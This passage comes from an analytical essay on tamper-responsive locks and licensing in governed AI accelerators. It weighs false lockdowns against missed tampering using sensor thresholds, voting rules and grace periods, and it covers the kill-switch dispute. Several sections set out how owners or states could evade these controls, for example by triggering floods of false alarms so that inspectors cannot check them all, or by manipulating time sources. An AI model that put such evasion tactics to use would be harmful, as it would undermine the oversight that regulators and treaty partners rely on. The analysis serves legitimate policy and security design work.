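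Subtle errors might do more damage than a lockdown, because a developer could spend months looking for the cause of a failed training run. The owner would notice a mass lockdown at once and stop trusting the hardware, so the attacker could probably use it only once. A mass lockdown would be most useful when speed matters more than secrecy, such as at the start of a war.

Aarne and Petrie consider how two blocs of states that distrust each other could share a design. Each bloc could make the secure enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to defeat. But Aarne and Petrie reject this arrangement for guarantee processors, because one bloc could hide flaws in the licensing mechanism and use them to restrict the other's chips.

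Another option is to give each device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly allow forbidden work, but either could lock every device by making its own processor give the wrong output. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and accepting the output that at least two of them give, so one bad processor could not force a lockdown. However, the blocs would have to agree on who makes the third, because anyone who controlled two of them could lock the chips or lift the rules.

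Inspecting finished devices would help against a batch that someone had altered in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose testing and imaging a random sample of perhaps one in a thousand. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the chance of including at least one in the sample would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

They would also allocate devices to customers at random, which would make it hard to aim a bad batch at one victim. If 1,000 of a million accelerators were compromised, a buyer of 100,000 would receive about 100 compromised ones. Neither measure works against a flaw in the shared design, because every device would have the flaw and still match the design. Someone would have to find it by studying the design itself.

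Aarne and Petrie propose a system whose purpose is forced lockdown. It is a mutual veto in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing by withholding operating licences. They don't expect states to use the veto regularly, but think it could give lagging states leverage to make leading ones slow down or share technology. They call it a less explosive variant of a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states deter one another from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

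They also describe the reverse rule, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. Disabling an owner's chips would then require all of those states to refuse. This would protect well against a single hostile government or a failed licensing server, but an owner who broke the rules could keep using the chips as long as one state was willing to help.

### Why not just break the chip?

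Someone standing next to a single machine would usually gain little from forcing a lockdown, because they can already smash the chip or cut its power. At most, a built-in erase feature may save them some effort. Some tenants would also gain little. Rowhammer attacks can already stop an Nvidia A6000 about once an hour through its normal error handling, so a temporary lockdown that ended with the same reset would add little.

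The argument is much weaker for an attacker outside the building. Today, cutting a data centre's internet connection does not stop a training job that runs entirely inside it. If the chips need operating licences, the same cut will stop the job once their allowances run out, so the lockdown mechanism gives the attacker a new way to stop the chips.

It also lets one person disable far more chips. An insider who needed five minutes to open a server and damage an accelerator would take more than 80 hours to damage a thousand. The same insider might be able to turn off a building's cooling in minutes. Ordinary accelerators would slow down or shut off, and most would probably work again once they had cooled. If governed accelerators permanently disabled themselves at a temperature limit, the owner would lose every chip that crossed it.

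Some of the ways Petrie and Aarne suggest for disabling a chip would make a brief disturbance especially destructive. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through critical components, or a small electrical pulse could ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface. The chip could also contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage permanently closes, and be designed to stop working if they close. Each of these mechanisms is built into the chip, so an attacker would only have to set off a sensor for a moment to destroy it.

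A forced lockdown can also make the victim look guilty, because the owner is the obvious suspect when a chip's tamper sensors have gone off. If someone smashed the chip instead, the owner would clearly be the victim. An outsider could also make an honest owner look like a smuggler by delaying a chip's replies to location checks.

Under a treaty, the false appearance of a violation could matter more than the lost computing. Aarne and Petrie expect states to deter violations by threatening retaliation, which could include leaving the agreement. They argue that agreements based on verification may be fairly stable because the other side can respond quickly, so the first state to defect gains little. But a quick response leaves little time to investigate. If a third country triggered several hundred tamper alarms in one state's data centres, that state might appear to be preparing to break the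 treaty, and its rival might leave before anyone found the real cause.

### False alarms that help the owner

Petrie and Aarne treat AI developers under domestic regulation as possible covert adversaries, who may break the rules if they think nobody will notice. The risk of whistleblowers would probably limit a scheme to a few trusted employees, though dozens of people helped Volkswagen modify cars to cheat emissions tests. If inspectors made random visits, a developer would also have to limit any obvious tampering to a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost.

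An owner could also pass off lockdowns caused by its own tampering as false ones. At the middle rate estimated earlier, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 100 false lockdowns a year. If the owner locked another 20 chips while learning how to defeat the enclosure, the total would be about 120. Chance alone would produce a total at least that high in about one year in 35, so it would look unusual but wouldn't prove tampering. At the high rate of 2.4%, the fleet would have about 2,400 false lockdowns a year, and the owner could add nearly 100 before the total looked equally unusual.

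Twenty chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model from the protected system. Even a few plausible faults could therefore hide a serious attack.

An owner could also hide tampering by causing more false lockdowns than the regulator can inspect. Suppose inspectors can examine 200 locked chips a year, and 100 chips usually lock down falsely. If the owner caused 900 more false lockdowns by letting server rooms overheat, inspectors could examine only one in five locked chips, and a real tampering attempt would have an 80% chance of escaping inspection.

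How much the owner loses with this strategy depends on how the chips respond to an alarm. If each alarm permanently disabled a chip, the owner would lose 900 accelerators, or 0.9% of the fleet. If the chips restarted after cooling, the owner would lose only some working time. A mild response protects honest owners from accidents, but it also means an owner loses little by triggering false alarms deliberately.

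The regulator might eventually raise the temperature limit or let staff release overheated chips without an inspection. Both would be reasonable responses to a real cooling problem, but the same changes would help someone who later heated a chip to tamper with it.

Arms control offers a partial parallel. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials. They note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could do so undetected on a large share of a data centre's accelerators. Workers can also break a seal by accident, so a broken seal calls for an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. Unlike a tamper-responsive chip, a seal leaves the equipment running in the meantime, so the inspector can investigate a false alarm without imposing a heavy loss on an honest owner.

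Arms-control inspectors also have to deal with what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem", in which a government lets some accelerators disappear and plausibly denies taking them. Locked chips could disappear the same way if the owner claimed to have scrapped them. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Devices still in use would keep logs of when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain any gaps to inspectors. If a chip really was lost, the authorities could deny it further licences, which would reassure other states that nobody was using it.

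Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, with an investigation if the signal stops. This would leave less time for secret tampering, but an owner could create many gaps and blame them on an unreliable network. Comparing owners would help, because a fleet with ten times as many gaps or alarms as similar fleets would deserve closer attention.

### The dispute over kill switches

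In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20, a chip made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export controls. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reported the claim that the backdoor could serve as a remote kill switch. On 6 August, GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) covered a post in which Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied that one existed.

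Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also rejects proposals by US policymakers to require such controls. It argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone, but it objects to a control built into the chip, which it calls a permanent flaw beyond the user's control.

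This argument applies directly to Foster's planned licensing bill, region locking and Petrie's security blocks, all of which would let someone other than the owner stop a chip. The concern about a single point of failure is well founded for Petrie's design, because the chips depend on licensing keys that nobody can replace. The argument applies less well to flexHEG's tamper sensors, which can respond without a remote command. Petrie and Aarne also want a design that outsiders can audit, whereas much of Nvidia's post is about secret backdoors. Still, the owner could not turn the sensors off, so Nvidia's objection to permanent controls would apply to them too.

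The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which also opposes encryption backdoors, extends the criticism to location checks under the Chip Security Act. It argues that the US government and its allies would use the same chips as everyone else, so a flaw in the mechanism could reveal where sensitive systems are or let an attacker disable them. It also concludes that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch, because section 4(b) of the Senate bill called for a study of ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips.

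That conclusion goes too far, because studying a mechanism is not the same as requiring it. The Center's concern is stronger for proposals from two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, for chips whose users must renew a licence or report data. An attacker who exploited a licensing mechanism could shut down the chips and any systems that rely on them. In health care or critical infrastructure, this could endanger lives if there were no backup.

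Nvidia and the Center both compare these mechanisms to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. A researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in it the following year. CAIS Action Fund replies that Clipper needed special hardware and let the government read private communications, while a location check could run as a software update and would not reveal what the chip is working on. Clipper shows that a mandated security feature can have serious flaws, but it offers little evidence about forced lockdown because its backdoor was designed to expose data, not disable phones.

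CAIS Action Fund's main reply is that the act does not need a mechanism that can affect the chip's work. The Fund favours using timing signals to locate a chip to within about 50 miles. A chip would keep running even if it had been moved, so an attacker who made the location check fail could trigger an investigation but not a lockdown. The software could still have security flaws, as the Center fears, but it would have no shutdown command for an attacker to exploit.

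The act's wording mostly supports this reply. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 did not require companies to include location tracking or remote shutdown. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from a group that supports the bill, describes a clause that prevents required mechanisms from affecting how advanced chips function and exempts chips exported for non-AI uses. Manufacturers could still add a kill switch voluntarily. The reply also covers only this act, so it does not answer Nvidia's objections to Foster's licensing plan or flexHEG.

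CAIS Action Fund also cites Nvidia's post as support, quoting the words "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The quotation omits the word "optional", which comes directly before "software features" in the post. A check required by law would not be optional. But Nvidia has since blurred the distinction between optional and required software by making its monitoring software compulsory for some overseas cloud providers.

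## Design choices that trade false lockdown against missed tampering

A manufacturer that builds a lock into an accelerator has to decide how much evidence of tampering should trigger it. Requiring less evidence catches more attacks but also locks more chips that nobody has tampered with.

### Where to set the limit

Designers of automatic shutdown systems for industrial plants face the same choice. Most of these systems shut the plant down when certain components fail or lose power, not just in an emergency. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* notes that this can make them prone to false trips. A false trip may cause lost production, stress on equipment and new hazards while staff restore the system (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008, *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*). IEC 61511, an international standard for these systems,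 requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips. The flexHEG requirements do not yet include such a figure.

Suppose an undisturbed sensor's readings follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A strong attack moves the average to 10, and a subtle one to 8. The sensor takes four readings a second, about the speed of the laboratory instrument that Staat and colleagues used. That is 126 million readings a year, so even a tiny chance of error in each one matters.

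| Alarm threshold | Untouched chips that lock in a year | Strong attacks missed | Subtle attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Practically all | 0.00003% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 12% | 0.003% | 2% |
| 7 | 0.016% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 8 | 0.000008% | 2% | 50% |

The last two columns assume that each attack affects only one reading.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. If a fleet has *N* chips and faces *A* attacks a year, its expected yearly loss is

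*N* × *r* × *F* + *A* × *m* × *M*

where *r* is the share of untouched chips that lock, *m* is the share of attacks the sensor misses, and *F* and *M* are the costs of one false lockdown and one missed attack.

In a fleet of 100,000 chips that disable themselves permanently, with one strong attack on the fleet a year, lowering the threshold from 8 to 7 would destroy 16 more chips a year and catch about 2% more attacks. That is worthwhile if a missed attack is at least as harmful as losing 750 chips. Lowering it to 6 would be worthwhile only if a missed attack were at least as harmful as losing about nine million. A milder response makes a lower threshold easier to justify. If an inspector could release locked chips, so that each false lockdown was equivalent to the loss of only a hundredth of a chip, the nine million would fall to 90,000.

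Real readings don't neatly follow a normal distribution, and Shaygan Tabar and colleagues found that a single fan could make a well-chosen threshold unusable. They pushed a needle 0.3 millimetres thick into a desktop computer at 250 positions and looked for changes in a radio signal inside the case. With the fan off, they set the threshold at the highest undisturbed reading, and the sensor missed 24% of the insertions on average. When they turned the fan on without changing the threshold, 83% of the undisturbed readings set off the alarm. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the sensor then missed 77% of the insertions.

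The researchers reduced both false alarms and missed insertions by tuning the adjustable radio surface inside the case. Moving the threshold had reduced one only by increasing the other. With the fan running and the threshold unchanged, the tuned sensor gave false alarms on 2.4% of undisturbed readings and missed 20% of the insertions.

### One sensor or two

When each sensor can trigger the tamper response alone, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, every added sensor is another source of false alarms. If a chip has ten independent sensors, each with a 0.01% chance of a false trigger in a year, its yearly chance of a false lockdown is

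1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Suppose the chip instead locks only if two sensors trigger within one second of each other. Ten sensors form 45 pairs, so if each triggers falsely at a rate λ, coincidences happen at a rate of

45 × 2 × λ² × *w*

where *w* is the one-second window expressed in years. This gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year for each chip. A fleet of 100,000 would have one such coincidence in about 350 million years.

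A real fleet would do worse, because one event can disturb several sensors. If 5% of each sensor's false triggers came from events that tripped all ten, such as a hard knock to the enclosure, the false lockdown rate under the two-sensor rule would be 0.0005% a year. That is still almost 200 times lower than before, but reducing it further would require better protection against knocks. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) uses operating experience to estimate the share of failures with a common cause in industrial safety equipment. A chip manufacturer would need equivalent data for its own sensors.

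The two-sensor rule also misses any attack that only one sensor detects. In Staat and colleagues' server, part of the case was mostly hidden from the antennas, and protecting that part would have required more antennas. If only one added antenna covered it, the two-sensor rule would leave it unprotected.

Overlapping sensors can reduce both false lockdowns and missed tampering. If three sensors cover the same spot and each independently misses 10% of attacks, a rule that triggers lockdown when at least two detect tampering misses 2.8% of attacks and ignores any single false alarm. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* identifies voting rules for industrial equipment that lower both the rate of false trips and the chance of failing to act. But this design requires three sensors at every spot, and it misses more attacks than letting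 any one of the three trigger lockdown, which would miss only 0.1%.

A chip could also respond differently to one alarm and to two. Some STMicroelectronics processors can either erase their secrets as soon as they detect tampering or lock some of them until software decides what to do. According to STMicroelectronics, the software can then erase the secrets if the alarm is genuine or unlock them if it is false. A governed accelerator could similarly pause after one alarm and destroy itself only if a different kind of sensor confirmed it. This would give an attacker more time while the secrets were still on the chip, and the attacker might try to take over the software that makes the decision.

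### Thousands of security blocks

False triggers are a much larger problem in Petrie's licensing design, where any of 10,000 security blocks can stop the chip. If each block had a glitch detector with the same 0.01% yearly false-alarm rate as the sensors above, each chip would average one false alarm a year. A connected chip could recover by getting a new licence, but the same rate would be unacceptable if each alarm destroyed the chip.

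A new licence can't repair a failed block. At the failure rate assumed earlier, one block in ten million a year, a chip has a 0.5% chance of having a block fail within five years. The designer could add spare circuits that let the chip work around a few failed blocks. But Petrie's design relies on attackers damaging the chip as they disable its blocks, and spare circuits would let the chip keep working despite some of that damage.

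Suppose an attacker tries to disable all 10,000 blocks and ruins the logic around one in every 1,000. The table shows how many dead blocks the chip should be able to work around.

| Dead blocks the chip can tolerate | Chips lost to faulty blocks in five years | Chips still working after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.000002% | 0.3% |
| 10 | Practically none | 58% |

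Tolerating one dead block would prevent almost all of the false failures, and 99.95% of attacked chips would still fail. Tolerating ten would prevent hardly any more false failures, but more than half of the attacked chips would keep working.

The chip could instead turn off only the part that contains a dead block. Petrie and Aarne say that one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has 192 processing units, so each unit would contain about 52 of the 10,000 blocks. The owner would then lose only about 0.5% of the chip's capacity to a dead block. However, the attacker in the example could use about 95% of the units, because damage to one would no longer affect the others.

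Spare circuits don't help if the blocks share a design flaw. Petrie suggests using several block designs so that one vulnerability can't unlock the whole chip, but each additional design could also contain a flaw that stops the chip from working.

### Matching the response to the purpose

Each of the milder responses gives an attacker an opportunity that destruction would remove.

| Response | Where it fits best | Security it gives up |
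|---|---|---|
| Slow the chip | Unclear signs of trouble, such as moderate heat | The attacker can keep working on a running chip |
| Suspend it until conditions return to normal | Cooling and power faults | The attacker can try again after each recovery |
| Lock it pending inspection | Owners who must admit inspectors | The chip stays intact, and the owner might refuse the inspection |
| Destroy it | Promises that the owner might openly break | Possibly evidence of how the attack worked |

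The right choice depends on the likely attacker. O'Gara and colleagues describe three levels of attacker. Those at the lowest level spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. Covert attackers spend much more but still want to avoid being caught, and open attackers spend heavily and don't care who knows.

Tamper evidence may be enough against attackers who fear discovery, if the aim is to verify past use. A tamper-responsive chip can also erase the key it uses to sign reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes key erasure the basic flexHEG response and treats permanent disablement as optional. A chip without its key could still compute, but its owner could no longer prove how it was being used. After a false alarm, an inspector could check the chip and arrange for a new key.

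Losing the key would not deter an owner who openly breaks a treaty. Permanently disabling the chips might, but only if the enclosure works well. Petrie and Aarne think state-backed attackers can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, although the cost per device is hard to estimate. If a state could cheaply open thousands of enclosures without setting off the sensors, a disabling response would mainly destroy chips after false alarms. The response would be more useful if each enclosure were slow and expensive to open, since a state would need thousands of working chips to train a frontier model.

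O'Gara and colleagues also mention deleting calibration values that a chip needs to exchange data. This could be a compromise, because a manufacturer that kept copies might be able to restore the chip after an inspection. But anyone who stole the copies might be able to restore the chip too.

Petrie and colleagues want the tamper sensors and response to be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely. This would prevent an intruder from sending a false tamper command to a whole fleet, although a remote tenant might still trigger a temperature sensor by running a demanding program. The separation also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a manufacturer that discovered after delivery that a sensor's limit was too tight could not change it with a network update. The sensors also could not receive a signal that the building's cooling had failed.

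### When milliseconds matter

Someone who copies a signing key can use it to make false reports from anywhere, so a chip has to erase the key before an attacker can read it. Detecting the attack may take much longer than erasing the memory. Staat and colleagues' laboratory instrument needed about 250 milliseconds for each full measurement, and their cheap radio chips needed about 700. A probe advancing at 20 millimetres a second would travel 14 millimetres between readings from the radio chips. The researchers had not optimised either system for speed and expected further engineering to speed them up.

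The chip has little time to wait for a second sensor before erasing a key. Erasing it at the first alarm is a reasonable choice if the chip can get a new key after an inspection, but a much worse one if losing the key permanently disables the chip, as with IBM's 4769.

An expired licence leaves far more time to check. If 100,000 chips kept working for an extra hour while they tried another connection, they would do 100,000 GPU-hours of unauthorised work. That is less than 0.5% of the roughly 21 million GPU-hours that the 54-day Llama 3 run could have used.

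Stopping a physical attack on the computing power itself may require a response speed between the two. The chip has to act before the attacker bypasses the guarantee processor or disconnects the tamper response. Either could take minutes or hours, though an attacker who had practised on other chips might be much faster. A designer could therefore have the chip erase its keys at once, pause, and use the remaining time to look for confirmation of tampering before destroying itself.

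### Longer deadlines and extra clocks

A longer grace period prevents many false lockdowns but gives a defiant owner the same extra time. Petrie and colleagues suggest making such deadlines adjustable. For example, the guarantee processor would block the chip unless it received a firmware update every three months, and the authorities could shorten or lengthen this interval as circumstances changed.

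A three-month interval would outlast almost any network failure. But shortening it during a crisis would mainly affect cooperative owners, since others could block the message shortening it. Cooperative owners would then be more exposed to outages just when attacks on networks might be more likely.

Staggered deadlines reduce the damage from a short failure at the licensor. If 100,000 chips each renew once a week, at random times, a 12-hour failure would lock about 7% of them. If all the licences expired at the same moment, the failure would lock every chip or none. Staggering works better for a fleet that runs many small jobs than for one large training run, which might stop as soon as a few chips locked. If the licensor staggered the deadlines by extending some licences by up to a week, an owner who lost permission could keep using half the chips for at least three and a half days longer.

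A chip that takes the middle value from three independent time sources ignores one that is wrong by years, but an attacker who controls two of them can choose the time the chip uses.

The designer also has to decide what the chip does when the time sources disagree so much that it can't rely on any of them. If it stops, an attacker can force a lockdown by making the sources disagree. If it continues on its internal oscillator, a dishonest owner can make them disagree to block a genuine correction. The chip could safely keep time with a continuously running oscillator for a month, then request help from the licensor. This would protect an honest owner from a brief attack on the time sources, but an owner who had already slowed the clock would gain up to another month.

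### Testing before arming

A manufacturer could first install the sensors with the destructive response disconnected and record each alarm that would have disabled a chip. Such a trial would have to be long. If the threshold equals the highest of *n* undisturbed readings and conditions stay the same, the chance that the next reading exceeds it is

1 / (*n* + 1)

Shaygan Tabar and colleagues based each threshold on roughly 250 undisturbed readings, so the chance that a new undisturbed reading raises a false alarm is about 0.4%. At that rate, a sensor that took four readings a second would raise a false alarm about once a minute, even though the original measurements produced none.

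By the same reasoning, a threshold set at the highest reading in 10,000 chip-years would produce about one false alarm in the next 10,000 chip-years, or 0.01% per chip per year. A manufacturer could collect that much data by running 10,000 chips for a year. It could also add a safety margin to the threshold, but it would then miss more subtle attacks.

Events that affect a whole building are too rare for such a trial, but engineers can use fault injection to cause them as often as necessary. If 300 simulated coolant failures locked no chips, the chance of a lockdown in a similar real failure would probably be below 1%, with 95% confidence. If a site's coolant failed once every ten years, those failures would then cause a lockdown less than once every 1,000 years.

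The result would apply only to the kinds of failure the engineers had tested. In Virginia, the counters disconnected data centres after three voltage dips in a minute, so a test with only two would not have revealed the problem. Engineers would need to vary the number, length and spacing of the dips, and repeat the tests on chips that had been through shipping, storage and several years of heating and cooling.

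The manufacturer would also have to test real tampering, because a sensor that never triggered would raise no false alarms. Staat and colleagues' robot test is a useful model because it measured missed attacks and false alarms under the same conditions.

After these tests, the manufacturer could arm a reversible response for a year or more, and then the destructive response if the records supported it. Until then, the chips would be easier to attack, and an owner who planned to break the rules would have a reason to act early. Seals and inspections could provide some protection in the meantime. Arming the chips later also requires either a message, which the owner might block, or a preset date, which could arrive before engineers had fixed a fault.

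Owners and rival states would want to see the test results before trusting the chips, but detailed results could help an attacker stay just below the alarm threshold. IBM and Private Machines publish little about their most secure enclosures, which Petrie and Aarne think is probably because hardware security often relies on secrecy. For a governed accelerator, the manufacturer could publish the rates of false alarms and missed attacks and let inspectors from each side examine the exact thresholds in private.
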